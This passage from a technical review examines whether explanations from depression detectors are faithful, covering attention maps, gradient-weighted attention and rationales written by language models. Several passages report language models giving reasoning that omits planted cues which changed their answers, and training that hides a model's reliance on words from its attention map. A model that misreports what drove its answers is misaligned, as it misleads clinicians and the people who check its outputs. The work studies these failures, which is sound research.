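A transformer such as BERT uses attention to update every word. For each word it computes a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of numbers. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words, and the resulting weights determine how much of each word's value goes into the new vector:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per word, and d is the length of a key. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and combines the results. The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a post of 20 words or word pieces produces 144 tables of 400 weights, or 57,600 weights. A developer who wants one number per word has to choose a layer and a way to merge the heads, and different choices can highlight different words.

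*Attention rollout* combines the attention weights from all layers into one table. It first averages the heads in each layer. Each layer also carries a word's previous vector forward, so the method then averages the result with a table in which each word's weight is entirely on itself. Finally, it multiplies the tables from successive layers together.

Suppose that after the averaging, "sleep" takes 0.7 of its new vector from itself and 0.3 from "cannot", while "cannot" takes 0.9 from itself and 0.1 from "sleep". If a second layer has the same weights, it raises the share of the vector for "sleep" that comes from "cannot" from 0.3 to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48.

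Rollout only tracks how attention mixes information between tokens, leaving out what the value vectors contain and how the rest of each layer changes them. It also gives the same result for every label, so it cannot show which words favoured each label in a detector that chooses between anxiety and depression.

### What the published examples highlight

MDHAN weights both words and tweets. *Hierarchical Attention Network for Explainable Depression Detection on Twitter* (Han, Mao and Cambria, 2022) instead weights whole tweets and, separately, the metaphors that other software finds in them. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) picks out a user's 16 riskiest posts and then weights those.

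Two newer models predict the severity of depression from a single post. *DepressionX* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and Yuan, 2025) weights words and sentences and adds a graph of depression-related concepts from Wikipedia. *AttentionDep* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) also weights pairs of neighbouring words.

| Detector | What the paper shows | What received high weights |
|---|---|---|
| MDHAN | one depressed user | a tweet beginning "One in four experience mental illness" |
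| Han and colleagues | two depressed users | tweets about allergies, a bad night and violent news; the metaphor LEVEL IS IMPORTANCE |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 of one depressed user's 16 posts | a post about taking antidepressants for the first time |
| DepressionX | example posts and a heatmap of words | swear words, slang and sexual references |
| AttentionDep | example posts for the severity levels | "abusive relationship", "diagnosed anxiety" |

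The tweet to which MDHAN gives the most weight states a statistic and contains no information about its author, so a charity or a journalist could have posted it. Zogan and colleagues present it as explaining the user's depression, but its high weight is better explained by how the dataset was built. According to Han and colleagues, who used the same collection, the depressed users had tweeted that they had a diagnosis, while the controls had never posted a tweet containing "depress". Talk about mental illness therefore separates the groups, whether or not the writer is ill. The weight may well be faithful to how MDHAN makes its prediction, but if so, the model is relying on a shortcut.

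Classification in this dataset does not depend entirely on such words. When Han and colleagues removed "depress", "diagnos", "anxiety", "bipolar" and "disorder" from all tweets, their own model's F1 on the validation data fell only from 0.973 to 0.928. But related words such as "therapy" remained, so the model may still have relied on the topic more broadly.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the antidepressant post received a weight of 0.202, about three times the 0.0625 that each post would get if all were weighted equally. A post about crying at the end of a film got 0.021. Zhang and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the weights are useful explanations. Unlike MDHAN's statistic, the antidepressant post describes its author, but like other mentions of medication, it suggests that the author is already in treatment.

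The metaphors are harder to interpret. In the phrase "greater risk", the software treats "greater" as a metaphor, because a risk is literally high or low, and records the mapping LEVEL IS IMPORTANCE. Han and colleagues suggest that this mapping may worsen depression by making things feel important and therefore stressful. They base this on two depressed users and show no controls, although "great" is a common word. The first user's top five metaphors also include ATHLETE IS AREA and MORPHEME IS EXTREMITY, which look like software errors. Including metaphors raised F1 by 1.1 points, and by 1.9 points when the explicit words were removed. This suggests that metaphors help prediction, but it doesn't support the theory about any particular one.

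The later AttentionDep paper calls DepressionX's explanations "not very informative", although the two papers share three authors. Word pairs are more useful to readers, since "abusive relationship" means more than either word alone. But the pair "diagnosed anxiety", which had a high weight in a post labelled severe, refers to a diagnosis of a different condition and is weak evidence of how severe the depression is.

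It is also unclear what a word pair's weight means in AttentionDep. The model compares word pairs with concepts from its graph and computes a weight for each combination, but the paper doesn't explain how these weights become one number per pair. The last step before classification averages all the word pairs equally, so the highlighted numbers don't show how much each pair counts in the average that the classifier receives.

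### What the maps leave out

MDHAN also uses posting times, follower counts, emojis, topics, and counts of symptoms and antidepressant names. These features reach the classifier through a separate branch that the attention map doesn't cover. Adding them raised F1 from 0.839 to 0.893. If these features caused the detector to flag someone, the map would still shade one tweet darkest, and a reader would take that tweet for the reason.

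Preparing the text can have a similar effect. Zogan and colleagues used NLTK, a standard language toolkit, to remove common words such as "the". If they used its default list, they also removed "I" and "not", so the map could not have shown whether a tweet was about its author or whether the author was denying something.

The small number of examples is a more general problem. A hand-picked case shows that a detector can produce a sensible map, but not how often it does. None of the five papers tests whether deleting the highlighted posts or words changes the score. Authors also tend to choose examples that make sense to them, and readers can easily find a story in any five tweets. Han and colleagues present one user who worries and then finds reassurance in their own words, and another who shares tragic news, and interpret both as behaving the way depressed people do. Almost any gloomy or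 anxious tweets would have fitted that interpretation.

A more convincing demonstration would use randomly chosen users, include controls and wrong predictions, and also show the same posts with shuffled weights. If readers found the shuffled weights equally sensible, the original weights would be poor evidence.

In *Heterogeneous Subgraph Network with Prompt Learning for Interpretable Depression Detection*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) make a different criticism, that MDHAN and the models by Han and Zhang explain predictions only through language, without connecting posts to psychological symptoms. This is a fair complaint about plausibility, but an explanation that named symptoms would still need to be tested for faithfulness.

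### Why a weight has no sign

An attention weight can never be negative, even if the word or post lowers the score. Suppose a user has three posts and the detector computes its score as a constant plus the sum of each post's weight times its effect:

| Post | Attention weight | Effect per unit of weight | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a wonderful holiday | 0.60 | −1.0 | −0.60 |
| lying awake at night | 0.30 | +3.0 | +0.90 |
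| a football match | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The holiday post has the largest attention weight, but it lowers the depression score. The post about lying awake has half that weight and is the only one that raises the score. A reader who sees only the weights would think the holiday post was the main reason for a high score.

AttentionDep's examples include a post labelled as minimal depression in which the word "disgustingly" still received attention. The attention map cannot show whether the word raised the predicted severity or had little effect on it. Ibrahimov and colleagues defend attention by noting that an input's effect on the output is scaled by its attention weight. That is correct for a simple weighted average, but the effect also depends on a second factor, which determines its direction and can be close to zero even when the weight is large.

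*Gradient-weighted attention* supplies the missing factor. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, which is the rate at which the output ŷ changes when that weight changes:

importance of word i = αᵢ × ∂ŷ/∂αᵢ

In the table, the effect per unit of weight is the gradient, so the last column shows gradient-weighted attention. Lying awake ranks first in that column, and the holiday has a negative value. AGRAD, which Kerz and colleagues applied to five conditions, belongs to the same family of methods.

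The products are exact contributions here only because the example is a simple sum. In a deeper network, the gradient describes the effect of a very small change and may not predict the effect of removing the post. It also measures the effect of changing each weight alone, although softmax lowers the other weights whenever one rises.

### Why a word's vector contains its neighbours

When a detector calculates attention weights, each word's vector already contains information about other words in the post. In MDHAN, a recurrent network first processes the whole tweet in both directions, so the hidden state for "sleep" can contain information about "cannot" and even "diagnosed". A high weight on "sleep" means that the vector at that position makes up a large share of the weighted average. If that vector contains information from "diagnosed", an attention map could highlight "sleep" even when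 the score depends mostly on "diagnosed".

The same thing can happen with posts. Zhang and colleagues pass the vectors of the 16 posts through a transformer before weighting them, so the weight of 0.202 applies to a vector that may include information from the other 15. Han and colleagues designed their network to avoid this by keeping each tweet's vector separate, so its weight applies to that tweet alone.

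The network doesn't completely isolate the tweets from each other, because it has two attention layers and the second layer's query depends on the weighted average of all tweets from the first. A tweet can therefore change the weights on other tweets while its own final weight stays low. The model needs the second layer, since F1 on one validation set was 0.985 with two layers and 0.542 with one.

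Context mixing also lets a developer hide a shortcut. Pruthi and colleagues penalised a model for attending to words known to be relevant, and its predictions stayed about as accurate as before (described in Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021, *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*). Trained the same way, a depression detector could in principle give "diagnosed" almost no attention weight while still using the word's information through neighbouring words.

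### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace started the dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. They first compared attention weights with other measures of importance. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) summarises the result as showing that the weights need not correlate strongly with gradients. Jain and Wallace then found very different weights for trained networks that left the prediction almost unchanged, and concluded that the original weights could not be a faithful explanation.

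The invented post shows how this is possible. "Cannot" and "sleep" have the same hidden state, (0, 1), and weights of 0.212 each, so together they contribute 0.424 × (0, 1) to the post's vector. Moving all of their combined weight to either word leaves the vector and the detector's score unchanged, but the attention map would highlight "cannot" in one case and "sleep" in the other.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had treated each weight as a number that could be set independently of the network that computes it. The network calculates raw scores from hidden states, so words with identical hidden states, such as "cannot" and "sleep" in the invented post, must receive identical weights. It could therefore never produce the alternative map, which gives "cannot" 0.424 and "sleep" 0.

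For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They also proposed putting the learned attention weights into a simple network that processes each word separately, to check whether they contain useful information on their own. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), they argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

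If two equally accurate detectors highlight different words in the same post, each attention map might still be faithful to its own network. But neither would show which words matter for understanding the patient, and a clinician who saw only one map could easily assume that it did.

Serrano and Smith tested the weights more directly in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They set the largest attention weight to zero and checked whether the model's decision changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the largest weight had more effect, but in the vast majority of cases it didn't change the decision. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because they used hierarchical attention networks, which typically weight ten or fewer sentences per document. The result is closely relevant to MDHAN, which is also a hierarchical attention network.

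If removing a highly weighted post doesn't change the model's decision, that doesn't prove the weight was misleading. If a depressed user wrote 20 posts about feeling hopeless, removing one would leave 19 that still justify the label. A more sensitive test would measure the change in the model's score, or remove several posts in order of weight.

Later work has narrowed the dispute without settling it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) repeated the training of networks with alternative attention weights. This produced different weights for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Depression detection is a classification task, where the results are less favourable to using attention as an explanation. The tasks may differ because many words in a post can support the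 same label, whereas the answer to a question is often in one place.

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) used human studies to test whether attention maps improved people's understanding of a model, and concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. Despite the title, the evidence is about whether attention maps are useful to people, not whether they are faithful to the model.

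### Repairing attention

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested raw and gradient-weighted attention on film reviews, news, hospital notes and tweets about drug side effects. They removed words, starting with those ranked most important, until the predicted label changed. If the ranking is faithful, the label should change after only a small share of the words is removed. They also tested a fix for context mixing. The network learns a score for each word in the vocabulary, independent of the words around it, and multiplies the word's attention weight by that score.

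The table shows the average percentage of words they had to remove. The last column is for the simplest version of the repair.

| How the network represents words | Raw attention | Gradient-weighted | Gradient-weighted, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59% | 52% | 29% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Recurrent network (GRU, as in MDHAN) | 57% | 43% | 16% |
| Convolutional network, which combines nearby words | 45% | 27% | 16% |
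| Simple network without context | 41% | 17% | 15% |

When words were removed in order of their raw attention weights, more than half had to go before BERT's label changed. Using gradients helped BERT only slightly but made a large difference for the network without context. This fits the view that the missing sign and the mixing of context are separate problems, and that gradients address only the sign. The repair improved BERT and the recurrent networks most, generally without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

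Tweets about drug side effects are probably the closest of these texts to depression posts, and raw attention did worst on them. On average, 88% of a tweet's words had to be removed before the label changed. Gradient-weighting reduced this to 77%, and adding the repair reduced it to 34%. The repair has to be part of the network during training, so a developer cannot add it to a detector that is already trained.

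*Order in the Court* (2021) lists other proposed fixes, including one that accounts for the size of each vector, since a large weight on a near-zero vector contributes almost nothing. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why researchers try to make attention faithful when other methods already measure the importance of inputs directly. This is a good argument for using attention at most as a first look at a detector already in use.

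### Choosing which posts to read

Attention weights are most useful for deciding which posts to read first when a user has hundreds of them. The weights are available as soon as the detector has run, whereas LIME would need millions of extra calls to the detector to cover a long history. The reader can also judge the suggested posts directly, so a poor suggestion wastes a little time but doesn't have to mislead anyone.

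Weights on whole posts suit this purpose better than weights on words, especially if the network keeps the posts separate, as Han and colleagues' does. A developer can then delete each of the five highest-weighted posts in turn and rerun the detector, which takes only five more calls. If deleting a post hardly changes the score, the interface should not present that post as a reason for the label. Deleting all five together would show whether several posts support the same prediction.

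The screening step in Zhang and colleagues' method identifies the text behind a score more reliably than the attention weights do. It compares each post with 24 short statements, such as "I feel sad" and "I am diagnosed with depression", most of them adapted from a standard depression questionnaire. Only the 16 posts most similar to any of these statements go to the classifier, so someone who reads those 16 has read all the text used to compute the final score, whatever the attention weights are.

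The selection also improved detection. On the eRisk 2017 data, F1 was 0.703 with these posts, 0.625 with posts chosen by clustering and 0.432 with the user's most recent posts. But the similarity scores are also sometimes wrong. Statements about sadness and depressed mood were among the closest matches for the post about crying at a film, although Zhang and colleagues describe the post as positive. An interface could reasonably list it under "posts to read", but labelling it "evidence of sadness" would be wrong.

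## Language models that classify a post and explain their verdict

A large language model can return a label and a reason for it, called a *rationale*, in the same reply. Because a rationale is written in ordinary sentences, it can, for example, describe "cannot" and "sleep" together as insomnia, which highlighting those words cannot do. Rationales are also the easiest kind of explanation to believe. But the model writes them by predicting likely next words, as it does all its text, and nothing in that process ensures that a rationale matches what produced the label.

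### Three ways to get a rationale

The simplest way to get a label and a reason from a language model is to prompt for both, often with worked examples, without changing the model. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024), in *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, prompted GPT-3.5 and other chat models with 30 posts that contained depressive symptoms and 30 that did not. They asked for a decision on each new post and, if the decision was positive, one excerpt to support it.

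Another way is to fine-tune the model on posts paired with a label and a rationale. The model learns to generate both, so its rationales resemble those in the training data, whether people or another model wrote them.

Reinforcement learning needs only the labels. The model writes several replies to the same post, each with some reasoning and an answer, and a program scores them. In a common method called GRPO, each reply's score is compared with the others:

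A = (reward of this reply − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of four replies have the right label and earn +1, and the other two earn −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so A is +1 for the first two replies and −1 for the others. Training then makes every word of the correctly labelled replies more likely and every word of the others less likely. It therefore reinforces a false sentence in the reasoning if the label is correct.

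### Before or after the label

A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the post and on what the model has already written. The probability of a whole reply therefore splits in one of two ways:

- Label first: P(label | post) × P(rationale | post, label)
- Rationale first: P(rationale | post) × P(label | post, rationale)

When the model writes the label before the rationale, the rationale cannot have influenced the label. It is a post-hoc explanation, even though the same model wrote both. It may still be accurate, because the signals inside the model that led to the label can also shape the rationale. But the label is also part of the text the model is continuing, and the most likely continuation of "depressed, because" is a good reason for that label, whether or not it is the reason the model chose it.

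If the model writes the rationale before the label, the label can depend on the rationale, but it doesn't have to, because the model can still use the post directly. For example, it could write three sentences about sleep and then choose the label because the post contains the word "diagnosed".

Models trained to reason often write a long *reasoning trace* before the answer and a short explanation after it. Many products show only the explanation. An interface should make clear which one it is showing.

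### Testing whether the rationale drove the label

Suppose a language model gives the invented post "I was diagnosed last year and I cannot sleep" the same scores as the toy detector, and explains its label by writing that the author has insomnia, a symptom of depression. A developer can check this explanation by removing words from the post and running the model again.

| Version of the post | Score | Label at a cut-off of 0.50 |
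|---|---|---|
| full post | 0.80 | depressed |
| without "cannot sleep", which the rationale cites | 0.60 | depressed |
| without "diagnosed", which it leaves out | 0.40 | not depressed |

The label stays the same when the words the rationale cites are removed, but changes when "diagnosed" is removed. This test works whether the model writes the label or the rationale first. As with LIME, a natural rewrite such as "I moved house last year and I cannot sleep" is a better test than deleting words.

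Removing words only tests the cues that someone thinks to remove. Planting a cue makes it possible to measure how often rationales leave out something that mattered:

1. Run the model on ordinary posts and record the labels.
2. Add a sentence that should make no difference, such as "My dog was diagnosed with arthritis last year", and run it again.
3. Keep the posts whose label changed to "depressed".
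4. Count how many of their rationales mention the added sentence.

If the label changes for 30 posts and six of those posts' rationales mention the dog's diagnosis, the disclosure rate is 20%. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the developer also needs to run the model repeatedly without the cue to see how many labels would have changed anyway.

The best-known early test of this kind is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and asked them to reason before answering. In one version, the correct answer in every worked example was option A. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. These cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models justified their wrong answers with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the cues.

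Training models to reason has reduced this problem but not removed it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, and neither study used posts about depression, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a detector's rationale would mention "diagnosed".

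A third test edits the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. The test doesn't work when the model gives its label before its reasoning, because editing the reasoning can't change a label the model has already given.

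An explanation can pass the editing test and still leave out what led the model to its label. Suppose the word "diagnosed" in a post leads the model to write a paragraph about insomnia, and that paragraph leads it to the label "depressed". Replacing the paragraph would change the label, so the reasoning did affect the verdict. But the reader would not learn that the model wrote the paragraph only because of the word "diagnosed". Only adding or removing that word would reveal this.

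### Rationales written for a known label

*MentaLLaMA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known model fine-tuned on mental-health rationales. Its training data has about 105,000 examples built from ten existing social media datasets. ChatGPT wrote the rationales after being given each post, its existing label and some examples written by experts. The developers then used automatic measures and human judges to check the rationales for correctness, consistency with the label and quality.

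ChatGPT was given the label and had to justify it, even if it was a proxy label that was wrong. A fluent model can write a convincing rationale for a wrong label, and a consistency check would not catch the error because the rationale and label would agree. MentaLLaMA was trained on these rationales. None of the checks tested whether a rationale had influenced a label, and MentaLLaMA's explanation could not have done so because the model gives its answer first.

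MentaLLaMA's developers report that its labels are nearly as accurate as those of the best ordinary classifiers. Later comparisons are less favourable. *Mental-R1* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the 13-billion-parameter version on eight datasets. Its weighted F1 (the average over the labels, weighted by how common each one is) was 75.3 out of 100 for stress, but only 42.0 for four levels of depression severity and 21.5 on another dataset with three levels. It scored 53.8 on a dataset labelled for risk of anxiety or depression, so a fluent rationale from this model can easily accompany a wrong label.

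In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model without rationales. They fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter Qwen-3 on six tasks covering stress, depression and suicide risk, with a number as the only correct output. Menta runs on an iPhone in about 3 GB of memory, so posts never have to leave the phone, which is an advantage for such private text.

Menta's accuracy was 82% for stress, 80% for depression and 75% for four levels of depression severity. The last figure is weak because 72.8% of the posts in that dataset have the lowest level, so a model that always chose that level would score about as well. When classifying users as at risk of suicide or not, Menta was right 51% of the time, although 78.4% of the users were in the at-risk group.

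The rationales appear only in three case studies. In one, a Reddit user describes a persistent problem with their tongue and asks for help. Menta correctly chose the lowest level of depression and cited the user's calm tone, while the original Qwen-3 chose "severe" and cited the user's distress. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught Menta to focus on signs specific to depression. The correct label supports the view that training helped, but the rationale adds little support, because Menta was trained without any check on its reasons.

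In the failed case, Menta classified a supportive discussion thread as suicidal behaviour, the second-highest of five levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the thread's length, its several voices, and placeholder text that repeated the phrase "Hyperactive behavior". They could have tested the phrase's effect by deleting it and running Menta again; if it was the cause, the label should change. They do not report doing this, and they did not test the rationales in the two successful cases either.

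### Quoting the post as evidence

A rationale is easier to check when the model is asked for an excerpt from the post instead of free text. A reader can quickly see whether the quoted words appear in the post, and a developer can compare them with the evidence experts marked. When Bao and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 for excerpts, 1.5% failed to match the post exactly, so invented quotations were rare. However, an exact quotation can still be irrelevant to the label.

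The main comparison was between joint and separate models. A joint model receives a post and writes, for instance, "positive", followed by one or more excerpts. In the separate design, one model classifies the post, and if the label is positive, a second model, T5, picks the excerpts. The training data came from two Reddit collections in which annotators had marked sentences showing depressive symptoms.

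The table shows results for the two collections combined. The test set had 223 posts with symptoms and 1,112 without. The last column gives an F1 score for how well the words in a model's excerpts match those that annotators marked.

| System | Design | Posts labelled correctly | Symptom posts found | Match with marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT5 | joint, fine-tuned | 95% | 209 | 0.50 |
| WBART | joint, fine-tuned | 94% | 211 | 0.48 |
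| BERT, then T5 | separate, fine-tuned | 95% | 211 | 0.46 |
| MentalBERT, then T5 | separate, fine-tuned | 96% | 211 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | joint, prompted | 91% | 200 | 0.19 |
| MentaLLaMA | joint, prompted | 77% | 191 | 0.17 |

MentaLLaMA found most of the symptom posts, but its overall accuracy was lower than the 83% that labelling every post "no symptoms" would have achieved. The prompted models' excerpts matched the annotators' poorly, partly because the models had to choose a single excerpt, and a long post may contain several good ones, of which the annotators marked only one.

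The evidence is mixed for Bao and colleagues' suggestion that joint training makes explanations more coherent. The joint models matched the annotators better on the combined data and when trained and tested on the larger collection. On the smaller collection, the separate models did better, scoring 0.54 to 0.60 against the joint models' 0.48.

The separate design is weak on faithfulness because T5 receives the post but no information about how the classifier reached its decision. If BERT flags a post because of "diagnosed" and MentalBERT flags it because of "cannot sleep", T5 cannot give them different explanations. Its excerpts show what an annotator would probably have marked.

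The joint models don't solve this, because they also write the label first. Another experiment by Bao and colleagues suggests that labelling and explaining are partly independent skills. With 200 training examples, the models they tested already scored above 0.9 on classification, but the quality of the excerpts they gave as evidence kept improving as the number rose to 800 and levelled off only at around 2,000.

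Two psychologists and a speech therapist also rated WT5's explanations of 209 posts. They judged 73%, 53% and 77% of the explanations relevant, an average of 68%. All three accepted 86 explanations, all three rejected 25, and they disagreed on the other 98. Pairs of raters agreed 69% of the time on average, compared with about 55% if each rater had given the same share of "relevant" ratings at random.

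The experts were told to judge whether an excerpt gave information about a depressive symptom and matched the post. They were not asked whether it was the reason for the label, and they couldn't have known. WT5 labelled 209 symptom posts correctly, the same number, so the experts apparently saw no explanations for false alarms. Those explanations matter most in practice, because a convincing excerpt could persuade a clinician to accept a wrong label. Bao and colleagues did not remove the excerpts from the posts to see whether the labels changed, though this test would have been easy to add.

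### Rewarding a line of reasoning

Mental-R1 writes its reasoning before the label, so the reasoning could at least affect the result. Wang and colleagues trained it from the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a modified form of GRPO. It has to go through five stages taken from appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate events:

1. the event or situation in the post
2. what it means to the writer, such as a threat
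3. whether the writer feels able to cope with it
4. the writer's likely emotions and behaviour
5. the writer's probable mental state

The reward for each reply has two parts:

reward = format score + η × answer score

The format score is +0.5 if all five stages are present, in order and not empty, and −0.5 otherwise. The answer score is +1 for the right label and −1 for a wrong one, and η gives more weight to rare labels and small datasets. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is true, so a reply that misreads the post in all five stages but ends with the right label scores as high as a careful one. A separate term keeps the model close to its original way of writing, which makes gibberish unlikely but does not penalize fluent misreadings.

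Wang and colleagues also wanted the reasoning to move from doubt to certainty, as they believe a clinician's does. They added a term that rewards or penalises the model's uncertainty about its next word, with this coefficient for stage t:

β = −0.06 × tanh(t − 3.5)

This gives about +0.059, +0.054 and +0.028 for the first three stages, and −0.028 and −0.054 for the last two, so the model learns to vary its wording early and write confidently at the end. The term applies to both right and wrong answers, so a confident final stage is not a sign of strong evidence in the post.

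The training clearly improved the labels. The table shows weighted F1 scores for four of the eight datasets.

| Task | Mental-R1 | Without the five stages | Standard GRPO | GPT-5, not trained on these data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, yes or no | 80.6 | 76.0 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| Risk of anxiety or depression, yes or no | 63.6 | 59.7 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| Depression, three levels | 57.1 | 54.1 | 47.4 | 36.2 |
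| Depression, four levels | 78.9 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 62.2 |

The gap between Mental-R1 and GPT-5 exists partly because Mental-R1 learned how each dataset's annotators used their labels. Only the second row concerns anxiety, and its label doesn't separate anxiety from depression.

Removing the five stages lowered the score by an average of 3.1 points across the eight datasets. This is some evidence that structured reasoning helps, but the comparison is between two differently trained models, so it doesn't show that the reasoning about a particular post determined that post's label.

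Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with someone who functions well outwardly but sleeps badly and feels empty. The model trained with standard GRPO emphasised the outward functioning and answered "not depressed". Mental-R1's reasoning covered both, gave more weight to the inner signs and led to the answer "moderately depressed", which matched the annotation. The reasoning is sensible, but the label could have come directly from the words about sleep and emptiness, without depending on the five stages. Wang and colleagues report no test of this, such as replacing the stages with those written for a different post and having the model answer again.

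### Ten models and 80 teenagers' messages

Even if a rationale accurately describes how a model reached its answer, the evidence may not support that answer. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, studied this with private messages instead of public posts. Eighty adolescents aged 12 to 18, recruited through a larger study of depression and suicide risk, donated about 2.41 million Instagram direct messages and filled in eight questionnaires about the past month. The researchers then used ten reasoning models with 8 to 120 billion parameters to predict the questionnaire answers.

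The models received much less text than the total suggests, because they were given only messages from the 30 days before each questionnaire, while the typical archive covered about two years. The researchers ran all ten models on secure computers and never read the messages themselves. The study concerns experiences related to depression and anxiety, such as conflict, support and sleep, because none of the eight questionnaires measures how severe either condition is.

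Ding and colleagues tried four ways of giving the models evidence. In the first two, the models read the raw messages in batches or worked from structured notes on up to 25 conversations. In the other two, a search program looked for relevant messages, using either the questionnaire's own wording or phrases closer to how teenagers write, such as saying they are still awake at a certain hour. The last method worked best overall, and the table shows its results, averaged over the ten models. "Closeness" is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale's range. The next column shows how often the predicted and reported scores fell in the same quarter of the scale.

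| What the questionnaire covers | Closeness | Same quarter | Correlation with reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad experiences with peers | 91.6% | 90.4% | 0.27 |
| Discrimination | 87.2% | 61.0% | 0.31 |
| Talking about mental health | 82.0% | 50.7% | 0.38 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83.3% | 51.4% | −0.14 |
| Belonging | 76.1% | 30.6% | 0.05 |
| Problematic social media use | 74.0% | 35.8% | −0.23 |
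| Sleep and social media | 73.9% | 29.5% | 0.05 |
| Supportive messages | 69.4% | 26.1% | −0.22 |

The closeness figures make the models look more accurate than the correlations do. For comparing oneself with others, the predictions were on average within 17% of the scale's range but did not separate high scorers from low scorers. The models mostly predicted scores near the middle, and their predictions varied less than half as much as the real scores. For supportive messages, the models chose the right quarter of the scale about as often as random guessing would.

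The models did better when the questionnaire asked about events that can happen in a message, such as an insult or a conversation about self-harm. Even on those questionnaires, the highest correlation was 0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between participants. With only 73 to 80 participants per questionnaire, the negative correlations are probably not meaningful in themselves.

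Searching with the teenagers' phrasing instead of the questionnaire's wording raised the share of exactly correct answers about peers by 12.8 points, but lowered closeness for supportive messages by 3.3 points. For supportive messages, the predictions became worse even though the search had presumably found messages that were more clearly on the topic.

To find out why, Ding and colleagues analysed 204 reasoning traces, half from predictions with small errors and half from predictions with large ones. A language model first replaced private quotations with short descriptions such as "emotional support offered". Two annotators then coded 40 traces sentence by sentence, with high agreement. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed codes for the rest, and a person checked every one.

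These are some of the large errors. Belonging is scored from 1 to 7 and the others from 0 to 4.

| Questionnaire | Reasoning in the trace | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive messages | friends listened and offered help, so the score should be high | 3.8 | 0 |
| Supportive messages | the exchanges were casual, or the participant was the one giving support | 0 | 3.2 |
| Belonging | affectionate language and many conversations show closeness | 7 | 2 |
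| Problematic use | no message links social media to anxiety or withdrawal | 0 | 3.33 |
| Talking about mental health | counted friends' disclosures together with the participant's own | 3.5 | 0 |

Ding and colleagues mainly conclude that the models treated visible support as proof that a person felt supported. The belonging questionnaire is good evidence for this because it measures how connected and close to others participants felt, and someone can send many affectionate messages and still feel alone.

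The supportive-messages questionnaire, Ding and colleagues' clearest example, fits the conclusion less well because it mostly measures events rather than feelings. Its items cover how often a friend or follower posted or messaged to help, to listen or to show that the participant could count on them. If a participant reported no such messages and the archive contained several, the participant may have forgotten them or not seen them as help, or the model may have misread them. If a participant reported support that the model did not find, it could have arrived on another platform.

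In the problematic-use case, a model made a different mistake by treating a lack of evidence as a sign that the problem was absent. Few teenagers would write to a friend that they feel withdrawal when they put down their phone. The instructions allowed the models to give no answer if the evidence was insufficient, but this trace mentions the lack of evidence and still ends with a score of zero. The scoring also did little to reward declining to answer. Each prediction was the median of five runs, and Ding and colleagues left out runs without an answer, so a model that declined four times and guessed once would have been scored on its guess.

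Unsupported claims about feelings were about equally common in traces with large errors (0.76% of codes) and small errors (0.69%), so the sentence counts do not show that these claims caused the errors. The traces differed more in checking. In the more accurate traces, 37% of sentences mainly went back over an earlier step, compared with 28% in the less accurate ones. This doesn't prove that checking helped, because an easier question may both leave more to verify and produce smaller errors.

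All of this analysis assumes that the traces reveal how the models reached their scores. The models wrote the traces before their answers, but Ding and colleagues did not edit any traces or remove the cited messages to see whether the scores changed. They could have tested the assumption directly by removing the supportive messages cited for the prediction of 3.8. If the score had stayed high, the reasoning about support would not have explained it.

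Ding and colleagues recommend that systems separate observations, inferences and unknowns, and then ask the person. For the invented post, the observation would be that the author reports a diagnosis and trouble sleeping. Current depression would be an inference, because the post doesn't name the diagnosis, and a new baby or a noisy street can also keep someone awake. How long the sleeplessness has lasted would be unknown, but the author could answer that in a sentence. They have not yet tested such a system.

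## Language models that put another classifier's output into words

Some developers use a conventional classifier to assign the label and a separate LLM to write the explanation. Because the LLM plays no part in the classification, its explanation is always post hoc, and how much it can reveal about the classifier depends on what the developer passes to the LLM.

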